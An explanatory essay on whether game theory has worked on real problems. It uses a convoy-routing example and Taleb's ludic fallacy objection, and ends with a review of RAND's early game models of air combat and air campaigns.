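# Does game theory work on real problems? The documented cases and the ludic fallacy objection

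## How is a real situation turned into a game, and what counts as using one?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Chess is the usual example, and elections, wage bargaining and arms races also qualify. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* traces the subject to parlour games. James Waldegrave analysed the French card game Le Her in 1713, and the mathematician John von Neumann published a general theory of such games in 1928. In 1944 von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern applied the theory to economics in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. A few years later John Nash introduced the idea of equilibrium that most applications now use.

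People have disagreed about game theory's practical value from the start. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, quotes a Pentagon analyst who hoped the theory would work, just as people had hoped in 1942 that the atomic bomb would. He also quotes Patrick Blackett, who had organised British operational research during the war and thought investors and card players would have quickly adopted the theory if it were useful. Advocates have since credited it with guiding Cold War strategy, designing auctions worth billions, matching doctors to hospitals and scheduling security patrols. Critics who follow the essayist Nassim Taleb answer that treating a real situation as a game confuses a simplified model with the real world. Judging between them requires knowing how a situation is turned into a game and what would show that doing so helped anybody.

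### A convoy and a raider

A supply convoy can reach port by a northern or a southern route, and an enemy raider can patrol one of the two. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice. The convoy loses 4 ships if both go north, 2 if both go south, and none if they take different routes.

In game theory, a game is a model that lists the players, the moves open to each, what each knows, and the payoff each gets from every combination of moves. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. Here the raider's payoff is the number of ships sunk, and the convoy's is the same number with a minus sign. This makes it a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss.

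| Ships the convoy loses | Raider goes north | Raider goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy goes north | 4 | 0 |
| Convoy goes south | 0 | 2 |

No fixed choice is safe for the convoy. If it always goes north, the raider will learn the habit and sink 4 ships a crossing. Always going south looks prudent, and costs 2. The convoy can do better with a mixed strategy, a rule for choosing among moves at random with set probabilities. Let it go north with probability *p*. Then its expected loss, meaning the average over many crossings, is

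- 4*p* if the raider goes north,
- 2(1 − *p*) if the raider goes south.

A raider who knows *p* will choose the route with the larger expected loss, so the convoy wants to make that loss as small as possible. Raising *p* increases the expected loss if the raider goes north, 4*p*, and reduces the expected loss if it goes south, 2(1 − *p*), so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This gives *p* = 1/3 and an expected loss of 4/3 ships. The raider's calculation has the same form. If it goes north with probability *q*, the convoy expects to lose 4*q* by going north and 2(1 − *q*) by going south, and the raider can guarantee itself the most by making these equal, again at 1/3. The raider goes north only one time in three, even though it would sink more ships if it met the convoy there, because the convoy mostly avoids that route.

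These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. If the convoy goes north a third of the time, the raider averages 4/3 whatever it does. The convoy's average against the raider's strategy is likewise the same whatever the convoy does. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium if the players can randomise.

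Many games have more than one equilibrium. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a deer together or each catch a hare alone, but a hunter who goes for the deer while the other hunts hares gets nothing. Both hunting deer and both hunting hares are equilibria. The game is not zero-sum, because the players can gain together, and the definition of equilibrium alone is not enough to predict which of the two will happen.

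### What the modeller settles before calculating

The algebra took only a few lines, but how well the answer applies to actual ships depends on how the table was filled in. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much of the hard work lies in this step, because real situations seldom arrive with labels such as "strategy" attached. In a US Army monograph, *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, Cantwell (2003) found it challenging to reduce a complex military situation to a table, rather than to solve the table, and proposed a ten-step procedure just for valuing the outcomes.

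The economist Eric Rasmusen (2009) says in his lecture slides that a modeller must specify the players, actions, payoffs and information. The convoy story involved an unstated choice about each of these.

The players were two captains. The story left out the escorts, the admirals and any clerk who might sell the sailing orders. A modeller could add the weather as "Nature", Rasmusen's term for a pseudo-player that acts at random with probabilities the modeller sets.

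The moves were two routes for a convoy that sails as a single group. *A Game Theory Model of Convoy Routing*, the condensed version of a study done in 1953 for the US Navy's Operations Evaluation Group, allows many more moves, because one side spreads its ships and its escorts separately over various routes while the other spreads its submarines. The situation at sea doesn't dictate either list of moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes deciding which actions count as "available" as a practical judgement that better modelling may revise.

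The payoffs treated the loss of four ships as exactly twice as bad as the loss of two. Calculations with mixed strategies need such numbers because a ranking can't be averaged. But suppose the garrison at the port can survive the loss of two ships and will starve if it loses four. Then the 4 in the table should perhaps be an 8. For losses *a* in the north and *b* in the south, the convoy should go north with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*) and will lose *ab*/(*a* + *b*) on average. With 8 and 2, that means going north one time in five, with an expected loss of 1.6. A planner who sticks to one in three exposes the convoy to an expected loss of about 2.7. The difference matters, though the advice is still of the right kind. Gordon Tullock made a similar complaint, that people who dislike risk would not play the equilibrium of a small betting game. His colleague, the economist Roger Myerson, replied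 in *Value of Game Theory* that this called for a second model that included the dislike of risk, and was not an objection to game theory as such.

Information matters at least as much. In the story, each side chose without knowing the other's choice. If the raider has broken the convoy's cipher and reads each day's route, it will always be waiting. If the convoy keeps randomising, as the original equilibrium strategy requires, it loses 8/3 ships on average, while the naive strategy of always going south loses 2.

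Suppose the staff left out a third route, a shallow coastal channel that their chart marks as impassable. If the convoy can get through and the raider cannot follow, the convoy should take the channel every time and lose nothing. Randomising between north and south would needlessly lose an average of 4/3 ships a crossing. If both can use the channel, and the raider sinks one ship when they meet there, the convoy should take the channel four times in seven, the southern route twice and the northern route once, for an expected loss of 4/7 of a ship. If only the raider knows the channel, and can use it to wait off the port, where every route ends, it will sink 3 ships whichever way the convoy came. That loss is more than double the 4/3 calculated for the two-route game, and no mixture of north and south will reduce it.

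In each of these cases the algebra for the two-route table is still correct, so checking it would not reveal the problem. That is why the answer is worthless and not just slightly wrong. The channel is an off-model event, which is something that matters to the outcome but that the model does not list as possible. A game model assumes, among other things, that its table lists every move.

Myerson regards omissions as a normal part of modelling. A critic names a missing factor, the modeller builds another simple model to see how much it matters, and the process repeats. This reply is fair for any factor that somebody can name, but it does little for a convoy whose staff have never heard of the channel. A second problem is that game theorists usually assume that all the players know the model and know that the others know it. If a raider has a better chart, that assumption is false, and nobody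 on the convoy's side notices.

### Four uses

People put models like this one to four different uses.

- Advising a player: the convoy's commander throws a die before each sailing and goes north on a one or a two.
- Predicting behaviour: an analyst expects a year of logbooks to show about one northern crossing in three.
- Designing rules: a government that has worked out how bidders will respond changes its auction so that the winner pays the second-highest bid. Economists call this mechanism design.
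- Supplying concepts: a diplomat sees an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither armed.

Success at one of these is poor evidence of success at another. Advice and prediction are the easiest pair to confuse, because the same equilibrium serves for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) distinguishes between reading a solution as a recommendation about what players should do and reading it as a description of what they will do. If a greedy raider always heads north, where the bigger prize is, the prediction that it goes north one time in three is completely wrong, but a convoy that follows the equilibrium advice still has an expected loss of 4/3, as guaranteed. That advice is cautious, though, because a convoy that had noticed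 the raider's habit could have gone south every time and lost nothing.

It is also hard to tell whether a failed prediction counts against the theory, because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the fault may lie in the theory, in the table, or in the story that connects the table to the world. The randomising is open to interpretation too. Real captains rarely throw dice, and Myerson does not expect them to. He interprets a randomised equilibrium as a prediction that each player will act on small private considerations that the others cannot observe, such as the state of a boiler. The analyst can then be right about the one-in-three chance even if neither captain has thought about probability.

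A rule designer has to forecast not only how people behave now but also how they will behave under rules that nobody has tried. Work on national security often aims at both forecasting and rule design. A chapter in the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), for example, aims for reliable means to "predict and engineer policy outcomes". The conceptual use is the most widespread of the four and the hardest to fail at. Shubik (2001), in *Game Theory and Operations Research*, judged that the language and analogies of game theory had by then won broad acceptance. That is plainly true, but it could be true even if nobody had ever solved a game before making a decision.

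### Three grades of evidence

Before asking whether a model informed a decision, it has to be clear that there was a model. O'Neill has a good test for this, which requires a precise statement of assumptions and a derivation of the parties' best strategies from them. When he checked citations said to show game theory's importance to nuclear strategy, he found that many referred to something else. Some authors had run war games. Others had used poker or chess as a metaphor, or had merely considered the enemy's point of view, which O'Neill thinks is a habit as old as warfare.

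Others had drawn up a table but assumed the enemy's probabilities instead of deriving them. In the convoy example, if the staff believe from old logbooks that the raider goes north 60 per cent of the time, they can work out that sending the convoy north would lose 2.4 ships on average and sending it south 0.8, so they send it south. This is a sensible calculation, but it belongs to decision theory, which treats the raider's movements as chance events, like the weather. A game theorist derives the raider's probabilities from the raider's interests.

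When a genuine model exists, the claim that it "informed a decision" can mean three things. The weakest is that the deciders were briefed on the model or read about it in a memo. A stronger claim is that they would have decided differently without it. Showing this requires evidence of what they would otherwise have done, such as an earlier plan or minutes that record a change of mind. The strongest claim is that the model led to a better result. The Navy's 1953 convoy study is good evidence that its analysts had a game model of routing. It would take separate evidence to show that any convoy took a different route because of the model, and further evidence to show that this reduced sinkings.

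Choosing what the theory prescribes is not enough to reach even the first grade. In early 1943 a Japanese force was to sail from Rabaul to Lae, in New Guinea, and the American air commander George Kenney had to decide where to look for it. *Military Decision and Game Theory* (Haywood, 1954) analysed this decision and one other from the war as games. In Rasmusen's version of the payoff table, the Japanese commander does at least as well by going north whatever Kenney does, and Kenney's best reply is to search north. According to Zagare and Slantchev's *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, Haywood found that the commanders in both battles had chosen as the theory prescribes, and he took this to corroborate it. But Haywood was writing eleven years after the battle, and Kenney and his opponent could not have used von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, which came out a year after they fought.

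Kenney may not have faced the game in the table. *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea* (Bainbridge, 2016) says the Americans learned the convoy's origin, destination and date from radio intercepts, but not its route. A Royal Australian Air Force summary of the battle says the planners also deduced the likely route from codebreaking and other data. If that is right, Kenney searched in the north because he had good reason to think the convoy would be there, and the table recommends the same move without explaining why he made it.

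The third grade is rare mainly because it needs a comparison with something that did not happen. Chance makes that comparison harder. When both sides in the convoy game play their equilibrium strategies, the convoy has a 1/9 chance of losing 4 ships in a crossing, a 4/9 chance of losing 2, and a 4/9 chance of losing none. A commander who follows the advice may therefore lose 4 ships on the first day while one who ignores it loses none. Suppose the old practice was to go south every time, losing 2 ships a crossing to an alert raider. The new method saves two thirds of a ship per crossing on average, but losses in single crossings have a standard deviation of 4/3. It would take about sixteen crossings for the saving to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, and the raider, the escorts and the weather would have to stay the same throughout.

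Nearly fifty years after Haywood's article, Cantwell was still asking whether game theory improves military decisions, and his own demonstration also used a finished battle, Tannenberg in 1914. Game theorists have long had doubts about what counts as an application, as Shubik (1987) did in *What is an Application and When is Theory a Waste of Time?* Vahrenkamp (2018), in *Nominal Science*, goes much further and argues that game theory's success stories lacked substantiated applications in social, political and economic life. That is probably too sweeping for institutions that repeatedly make the same kind of decision, such as an auction house or a hospital matching scheme, because repetition at least makes a comparison possible. But even there, reformers usually change several things at once when they bring in a new design, and they hardly ever keep the old rules running alongside for comparison.

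## What is the ludic fallacy, and does it cover game theory?

Vahrenkamp complained that game theory's success stories lack documented applications. Nassim Taleb's objection could hold even where analysts built a model, solved it correctly and acted on the answer. Taleb, who traded derivatives for about twenty years, introduced readers to the phrase "ludic fallacy", from the Latin *ludus* (game), in chapter 9 of *The Black Swan* (2007). A Black Swan, in his usage, is a rare, unpredicted event with huge consequences. He thinks people learn about uncertainty from coins, dice and roulette wheels, and then expect uncertainty in the rest of life to behave the same way.

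According to the book's glossary, people commit the ludic fallacy when they study chance only in "the narrow world of games and dice". Taleb adds that real life has a further layer of uncertainty about what the rules are. He treats the fallacy as a case of "Platonicity", his word for focusing on clean, well-defined objects such as triangles and neglecting messier ones. He doesn't mention opponents or strategies in this definition, so it does not obviously apply to game theory.

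### The casino and the tiger

A think tank sponsored by the US Defense Department invited Taleb to a symposium on risk at a Las Vegas casino. He writes in *The Black Swan* that he planned to tell the audience a casino was the wrong place to discuss risk. In a casino the players know the rules, anyone can calculate the odds, and neither changes during a game. The randomness is also mild, because no customer can win a million times the stake. Taleb calls such an environment "Mediocristan", where no single observation can noticeably change the total, and contrasts it with "Extremistan", where one observation can outweigh all the others.

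Roulette shows how mild the randomness is. An American wheel has 38 pockets. A $100 bet on red wins $100 on 18 of them and loses on the other 20, so the house gains $5.26 a bet on average. The house can easily lose any one bet, but over a million separate bets it expects to gain about $5.26 million with a standard deviation of only about $100,000, so its chance of ending up behind is effectively nil. Economists who follow Frank Knight distinguish risk, where people can compute the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. Taleb replies that computable risks hardly exist outside casinos and laboratories.

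He then learned that the casino's worst troubles had come from outside gambling, although management had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on gambling theory and surveillance, largely to catch cheats. The casino lost about $100 million when a tiger mauled a star of its main show, Siegfried and Roy. (Gilbert's Bloomberg review, *Embrace Black Swans to Avoid Financial Disaster, Urges Taleb*, identifies the casino as the Mirage and dates the attack to October 2003.) A contractor who had been hurt on a building site and resented the settlement he was offered tried to dynamite the pillars in the basement. For years, an employee hid tax forms about gamblers' winnings in boxes under his desk instead of posting them, and the casino paid a large fine and nearly lost its licence. Kidnappers took the owner's daughter, and he broke gambling law by paying the ransom from the casino's funds. Taleb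 estimates that these events outweighed the risks the casino had modelled by nearly 1,000 to 1.

The details of this story are imprecise. An archived draft of the chapter, *The Ludic Fallacy, or the Uncertainty of the Nerd*, refers to the casino's "six largest" losses but describes four. The published book says four, but the fourth is "a spate of other dangerous scenes", and the kidnapping is the only example given. Both versions count losses that the casino "narrowly avoided" as well as those it suffered.

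Taleb doesn't show how he calculated the ratio, and it is hard to reconstruct. He says a single high roller can swing several million dollars in one bout of gambling. If the modelled risk was worth even $3 million, the off-model events must have been worth about $3 billion, and the tiger accounts for only $100 million of that. Most of the rest would have to come from disasters that did not happen, such as the explosion and the loss of the licence, and their value depends on how likely somebody thinks they were. The ratio also doesn't show that the casino wasted its money on controlling the modelled risks, because they were small partly as a result of that heavy spending.

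The story still illustrates an off-model event well. The casino's elaborate model of how it could lose money did not include a tiger attacking its own trainer, although the planners had imagined the animal leaping into the audience. But an event can be off-model without being unforeseeable. Taleb calls the hidden tax forms truly impossible to predict, yet an auditor could surely have listed "clerk fails to send the forms" as something to check.

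### Ninety-nine heads

The chapter's other famous example has two invented characters. Dr John is an engineer who works as an actuary, and Fat Tony is a Brooklyn dealmaker who has little use for textbooks. Taleb asks both to assume that a coin is fair, tells them it has landed heads 99 times in a row, and asks for the chance of tails on the next toss. Dr John answers one half, but Tony answers no more than 1 per cent because he thinks the coin must be loaded.

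Dr John is right about the question as worded, since it told him to assume a fair coin. Tony is right about any coin that a person might meet outside an exam. Probability theory has no trouble agreeing with Tony, provided that it starts from a suspicion instead of a guarantee. Suppose that before the first toss an observer thinks there is one chance in a million that the coin has two heads, and otherwise believes it is fair. Bayes's rule says to multiply the initial odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to the evidence. A two-headed coin makes 99 heads certain. A fair coin produces them once in 2⁹⁹ attempts, which is about once in 6 × 10²⁹. The odds that the coin is rigged are therefore

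10⁻⁶ × 2⁹⁹ ≈ 6 × 10²³ to 1.

The coin is now roughly 10²⁴ times more likely to be rigged than fair. The observer would have favoured the rigged coin long before the 99th toss. After 20 heads, the two hypotheses are about equally likely, because 2²⁰ is just over a million, and after 30, the rigged coin is about a thousand times more likely. Only an observer who initially gave the rigged coin a probability of exactly zero would still agree with Dr John.

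The calculation works because "two-headed" was on the list of hypotheses. A possibility that nobody listed is harder to handle. Suppose the coin is ordinary but the person tossing it is a conjuror, who can make it land either way and will keep throwing heads until somebody stakes a fortune on the next one. This also makes 99 heads certain. An observer who considered only fair and two-headed coins will be almost sure of heads on the hundredth toss, bet a fortune on it, and lose. Adding "something else" to the list doesn't help much, because nobody can say how likely "something else" makes heads on the next toss. Taleb (2008), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, uses the term "inverse problem" for the general difficulty that many different processes fit the same observations but lead to different predictions. The statistician Leonard Savage had earlier made a related distinction between small worlds,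 where people can list the possibilities in advance, and large ones, where they can't.

The conjuror also changes the problem from one of chance to one of strategy, because he chooses his throw in response to the bet. A game theorist would at least ask what the person tossing the coin stands to gain. So would Tony, whose motto is "Finding who the sucker is". Game theory may go wrong in other ways, but it does not treat an opponent's moves as chance events.

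### What Taleb says about game theory itself

Taleb says little about game theory in *The Black Swan*. He describes one of the guests in Las Vegas, an unsmiling professor of political science, as "perhaps good at writing Platonic models of something called game theory". Taleb and a colleague attacked the professor's use of financial metaphors until, by Taleb's account, he lost his arrogance. Taleb mocks the professor but does not describe any of his models or explain what was wrong with them.

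Taleb is friendlier to game theory in his endnotes, where he lists Colin Camerer's 2003 book on the subject as specialised reading, without complaint, and says in one line that poker "escapes the ludic fallacy". He gives no reason but refers the reader to another of his works. Presumably he means that a poker player must judge the other people at the table as well as know the odds of the cards. Yet von Neumann and Morgenstern analysed poker at length in their 1944 book, so if poker escapes the fallacy, then studying a game is not enough to commit it.

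Taleb's footnote about fighting, which he credits to his colleague Mark Spitznagel, comes closest to a criticism of game theory. Competitive fighting trains athletes to ignore whatever the rules forbid, such as a kick to the groin or a surprise knife, so the gold medallist might be the most vulnerable in a real attack. Taleb offers no evidence about how medallists fare in such attacks. But a bout is a game in the game theorist's sense, because each fighter chooses with the other's choices in mind. The footnote's objection is that the list of moves is too short, as it was when the convoy's staff left out the coastal channel.

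Taleb later widened the definition in *Antifragile* (2012). As quoted in Wealest's blog post *What's the Ludic Fallacy?*, the fallacy is now mistaking "the well-posed problems of mathematics and laboratory experiments" for the complex real world, with confusing casino randomness and real randomness as one example. A payoff table is a well-posed mathematical problem, so this definition can cover game theory directly. But using the table is a fallacy only if the user mistakes it for the real situation. A naval officer who solves the two-route table and then asks a local pilot about other channels has not made that mistake.

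In the same book, Taleb admires the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, best known for a model of bargaining, for refusing to claim that his theoretical knowledge has any direct practical use (quoted in Thompson, 2016, *On Fables*). Rubinstein compares economic theory to a fable, which can stimulate ideas and perhaps indirectly inspire practice but should not direct it. This view allows one of the four uses of game theory, supplying concepts to think with, but does not support a commander throwing a die before each sailing to follow an equilibrium strategy.

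### Payoffs without a ceiling

Taleb has directed a more exact version of the charge at psychology experiments. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people who are shown the odds of a single fixed payoff tend to overestimate small probabilities. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) accepts that this result is robust. He objects when researchers conclude from it that people worry too much about rare disasters, because real disasters have no fixed size. He writes that games are "necessarily truncating a dimension from reality".

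Take floods that cause more than some large amount of damage, *K*. A researcher who treats such a flood as a yes-or-no event will put the expected damage at *K* times the probability of a flood that size. The correct figure also has to include how far the damage goes above *K*. When damage follows a bell curve, the two figures converge as *K* grows, because a flood that passes a very high threshold usually only just passes it. They stay apart when the distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of damage above *x* falls only as fast as 1/*x*^α for some number α greater than 1. The correct figure is then larger by a factor that approaches

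α/(α − 1).

With α = 2 the factor is 2. With α = 1.15, which Taleb uses in an illustration, it is about 7.7. At the second value, someone who thinks such floods are twice as common as they are would seem too worried in a laboratory, but if they assume that each flood costs only *K*, they still underestimate the expected damage almost fourfold.

Taleb argues in *Real Life Is Not a Casino* that outside casinos and lotteries, people almost never face a single probability with a single known payoff. His example is Morgan Stanley, which had reportedly foreseen the subprime mortgage crisis and hedged against it, but still lost about $10 billion because it had not realised how deep the crisis would go. His argument matters for game models because a payoff table has one number in each cell.

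In *The Fourth Quadrant* he used these ideas to map where statistics can be trusted. The map separates decisions that depend only on whether something happens from those that also depend on how large the effect is, and mild randomness from wild randomness.

| | Mild randomness (Mediocristan) | Wild randomness (Extremistan) |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether it happens matters | First quadrant: statistics works very well | Second quadrant: few real decisions belong here |
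| The size of the effect matters too | Third quadrant: statistics works surprisingly well | Fourth quadrant: do not rely on statistical claims |

Taleb places casinos, dice and laboratory experiments in the first quadrant. The ludic fallacy is to suppose that most of life belongs there too because researchers have had their successes there. Life expectancy is an example of mild randomness where the size of the outcome matters. A woman who reaches 79 can expect about ten more years and one who reaches 90 about 4.7, so the expected remaining years fall with age. With financial losses, the average excess over a threshold grows as the threshold rises. In Taleb's data, losses worse than 5 units average about 8, and losses worse than 100 average about 250. For one portfolio exposed to British interest rates, the day the European Monetary System collapsed accounted for close to 99 per cent of the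 variation over twenty years.

For the fourth quadrant, he advises reducing the exposure instead of looking for a better model. A bank can hold spare capital, or arrange its contracts so that no loss can exceed a set amount, which moves it into the third quadrant. He adds in the same essay that an extreme error can be harmless in some situations, while a small one is ruinous in others.

Taleb's map sorts situations rather than methods, so game theory has no single place on it, and Taleb does not assign it one. A convoy that can lose at most four replaceable ships has a bounded loss. If losing the convoy could cause the garrison to fall, and then the front behind it, nobody knows how large the losses could get. The staff could use the same payoff table in both cases, but the fourth-quadrant warning applies only to the second.

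### The argument, premise by premise

Taleb never sets out a case against game theory step by step. Someone who wants to extend the ludic fallacy to strategic games could build one from his materials by starting with what a game model takes for granted:

1. All moves are listed.
2. Payoffs are known.
3. Rules stay fixed.
4. Players behave as the model says.
5. No large loss comes from outside the model.

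Parlour games come close to satisfying all five assumptions, because people designed them that way. According to this argument, at least one assumption is usually false in war, business and politics, and the people using the model often can't tell which. The model's answer can then be badly wrong even if the algebra is right, so correct algebra alone is not a good reason to act on the answer.

The assumptions about fixed rules and outside losses have the clearest basis in Taleb's writing. He says that casinos do not change the rules during a game, and *Glossary* includes uncertainty about the rules in its definition. His evidence about outside losses is the tiger and the tax forms. Some outside losses are simply unlisted moves, as when a raider uses a channel that is missing from the chart. The tiger is a different kind of loss, because the casino could have listed every move open to every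 gambler and cheat and still left it out of the model.

The other three need more reconstruction. The complaint about unlisted moves is in Spitznagel's footnote, though it concerns fighters and not theorists. On payoffs, Taleb considers one decision-maker who does not know how much is at stake. He does not discuss the opponents' payoffs, which a game model also needs and which may be harder to discover because opponents have reasons to hide them. He also never says that game theory misdescribes how players behave. His definition does not need that premise because it is based on dice, which have no preferences. The nearest thing in his chapter is the clerk who hid the tax forms for reasons that nobody could explain. Yet this premise applies most specifically to game theory, which differs from ordinary statistics in deriving other people's choices from their interests.

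A false assumption harms some uses of a model more than others. The greedy raider makes the analyst's prediction wrong, but the convoy keeps its guaranteed average. A channel missing from the model can remove that guarantee.

Some game theorists have begun to measure the effect of using the wrong model. In *Game-to-Real Gap* (2026), each player guesses what game it is in, solves that game and acts on the solution. The gap is the player's actual loss minus the loss its model predicted. When only the raider knows about the channel, the convoy's model predicts a loss of 4/3 ships but the raider sinks 3, so the gap is 5/3 of a ship. If the raider has instead broken the cipher, the convoy loses 8/3 ships and the gap is 4/3. This makes the objection more useful by distinguishing slightly wrong models from badly wrong ones. However, the definition assumes that each player knows how much it would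 lose in each outcome, which Taleb would dispute. Calculating the gap also requires knowing the real game, so the convoy's staff could not have used it as a warning.

The argument's conclusion is only that a solved game needs support from outside the model before anyone risks much on it. Myerson could probably accept that, since he expects modellers to keep adding what they left out. Critics often want to conclude that applying game theory to real problems is itself a mistake, but that would require at least one assumption to fail, with serious consequences, in nearly every application. Taleb himself allows models in three of the four quadrants of his map, and none of the examples in chapter 9 involves a game-theoretic model that failed in use.

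## Did RAND's early work on games change military decisions?

The people who tried hardest to apply game models worked at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that studied future warfare for the US Air Force. RAND later said its founders wanted the Air Force to keep the benefit of civilian scientific thinking, which had proved valuable in the Second World War.

Weintraub (2016), in *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality*, reviews the historian Paul Erickson's book *The World the Game Theorists Made*, which traces military interest in game theory to Warren Weaver, the wartime director of the Applied Mathematics Panel. Weaver wanted an index of "military worth", a single number for the gains and losses of an operation, which game theorists would call a payoff. In 1945 he referred his readers to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility. RAND's founders modelled it on Weaver's panel. Its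 first employee, the mathematician John D. Williams, steered his colleagues towards games that might contribute to a theory of air warfare.

In a January 1964 talk, *Games and Simulations*, Norman Dalkey of RAND recalled "a large effort" in those years and widespread attempts to apply game theory to military problems (Dalkey 1964). The theory was the first model that seemed to suit situations an opponent partly controls. In a zero-sum game, it also offered a safe strategy. A commander who follows that strategy can only gain from the enemy's mistakes, and can even announce the odds of each choice in advance, provided that each day's actual choice stays secret.

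### When to fire

Air defence planners in the late 1940s worried most about bombers carrying atomic bombs. O'Neill describes how RAND's mathematicians treated an interception as a duel in which a fighter and a bomber approach each other and each must decide when to shoot. An early shot will probably miss, but a plane that waits may never get to fire. The payoff was the probability of destroying the bomber, regardless of whether the fighter survived, which made the game zero-sum. Ignoring the fighter's survival was reasonable because an atomic bomb was so destructive.

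The simplest version takes only a few lines to solve. Suppose that each side has one shot and can tell when the other has fired. At a given range the fighter hits with probability *p* and the bomber's gunner with probability *q*, and both probabilities rise as the range closes. A fighter that fires first destroys the bomber with probability *p*. If the gunner fires first and misses, which has probability 1 − *q*, the fighter can close in until it is certain of a hit. The fighter should therefore wait as long as *p* is below 1 − *q*, and fire at the range where

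*p* + *q* = 1.

The gunner should fire at the same range. If the fighter is always twice as accurate as the gunner, that is the range at which the fighter has a 2/3 chance of hitting and the gunner has a 1/3 chance, so the bomber's chance of destruction is 2/3. If the pilot fires too early, when *p* is only 1/2, the bomber's chance of destruction falls to 1/2.

In a duel where neither side can tell whether the other has fired, the timing has to be random. If both duellists are equally skilled, their accuracy rises steadily from 0 to 1, and killing the opponent counts as 1 and being killed as −1, each should hold fire until accuracy reaches 1/3. Each should then pick a moment at random, favouring the earlier ones, so that half the time the shot comes before accuracy reaches 45 per cent. The Black Vault's *Index of /afhracollection/RAND studies* lists a July 1949 paper called "A Bomber-Fighter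 duel II" and another from the same month that applied game theory to telling friend from foe.

In the late 1950s RAND's analysts studied the timing of missile launches. Crews had to raise the first intercontinental missiles out of their shelters and prepare them for firing, and the missiles were more vulnerable while outside. In the game, the base commander chose a series of firing times, the attacker chose when the warheads would arrive, and the payoff was the number of missiles launched. The solutions remained correct for those missiles, but by 1962, O'Neill notes, the United States had begun to deploy missiles that could fire from inside their silos, and the problem lost some of its relevance.

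### Two bombers and one bomb

*The Compleat Strategyst* (Williams, 1954), a primer for readers who knew only arithmetic, gives a similar small problem. Two bombers fly together, one carrying the bomb and the other carrying equipment such as radar jammers. Because of the formation, one bomber is better protected by its partner's guns than the other is. An enemy fighter has time for a single pass at one bomber, and all that matters is whether the bomb gets through.

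| Chance that the bomb survives | Fighter attacks the exposed bomber | Fighter attacks the protected bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb in the exposed bomber | 60% | 100% |
| Bomb in the protected bomber | 100% | 80% |

The natural choice is to put the bomb in the protected bomber every time. An enemy who expects this will attack that bomber, and the bomb will survive 80 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that the commander puts it in the exposed bomber with probability *r*. Its chance of survival, in per cent, is then

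- 100 − 40*r* if the fighter attacks the exposed bomber,
- 80 + 20*r* if the fighter attacks the protected one.

These are equal, at 86⅔ per cent, when *r* = 1/3. The advice is to roll a die before each mission and put the bomb in the exposed bomber if it shows a one or a two. This cuts losses by a third, from 20 per cent to 13⅓ per cent.

The advantage of randomising depends on the numbers in the table, which Williams made up for an example he calls "hypothetical". If a bomb in the exposed bomber has a 40 per cent chance of surviving an attack instead of 60, a commander who still follows the one-in-three rule can count on only 80 per cent, no better than the natural choice. If the enemy can recognise the bomb carrier, perhaps because it flies lower or slower, randomising does harm, as it did when the raider had broken the convoy's cipher. The bomb then survives 73⅓ per cent of the time,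 against 80 per cent with the natural choice.

Williams warned that once a table exists, "we have already glided over many of the real difficulties". One is putting all the payoffs on a single scale when the outcomes may involve dollars, uranium and lives. Another is listing every action open to the players without cutting the problem off from its surroundings. A critic using Taleb's arguments against game theory would start with the same two assumptions, that all moves are listed and payoffs are known. Williams thought the theory was in its infancy and could so far make only "scattered contributions", though he added that the military accomplishes a lot with imperfect tools.

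### Dividing an air force

RAND's most ambitious games concerned whole air campaigns. *Optimal Tactics in a Multistrike Air Campaign* (Dresher, 1954) analysed a series of strikes in which each side divides its aircraft between attacking the enemy's air force and attacking surface targets. *A Game Theory Analysis of Tactical Air War* (Berkovitz and Dresher, 1959) included a third task, air defence, which weakens the enemy's attacks on one's own aircraft. In that game, only support for ground troops adds directly to the payoff.

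Some of the logic is clear without solving the full game. On the last strike, both sides should send all their aircraft to support the troops, because destroying an aircraft that will not fly again gains nothing. Before that, attacking airfields can be worthwhile because it reduces the enemy's later sorties. Suppose there is no air defence, the payoff is one side's ground-support sorties minus the other's, and each sortie against an airfield destroys a fifth of an aircraft on average. With *n* strikes still to come, an airfield sortie prevents roughly *n*/5 later enemy sorties but gives up one sortie in support of the troops today. It is therefore worth flying when more than five strikes remain. A commander could use that advice, but commanders seldom know how many strikes remain in a war.

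Analysts hoped to draw general principles from such models rather than follow the solutions to the letter. According to O'Neill, a recurring principle was that the stronger air force should split its attack, while the weaker one should concentrate on a point chosen at random. He thought the division of aircraft might affect the course of a conventional war in Europe, but found that analysts comparing NATO's forces with the Soviet bloc's ignored it.

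### "Down to a trickle"

According to Dalkey, enthusiasm at RAND faded "rather quickly", and military work on games "died down to a trickle". One reason he gives is that games with interesting military content proved too hard to compute, even some with few variables. As a rough illustration, if each side in a ten-strike campaign assigns its whole force to one of three tasks for each strike and fixes all ten choices in advance, it has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 plans. A table pairing every plan with every opposing plan then has about 3.5 billion cells. Dalkey reports that in 1964 a RAND program could run and reduce a table of about 25,000 cells in two minutes. At that speed the ten-strike table would take about six months, and it would be larger still if the plans let commanders react to earlier strikes, as real commanders do.

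Dalkey's other reason is that most wars are not zero-sum, though their individual battles are. Both sides can lose disastrously in a nuclear war, and Thomas Schelling put this shared danger at the centre of his work on deterrence. The available solutions for non-zero-sum games usually required some cooperation between the players, which Dalkey thought a poor fit for war.

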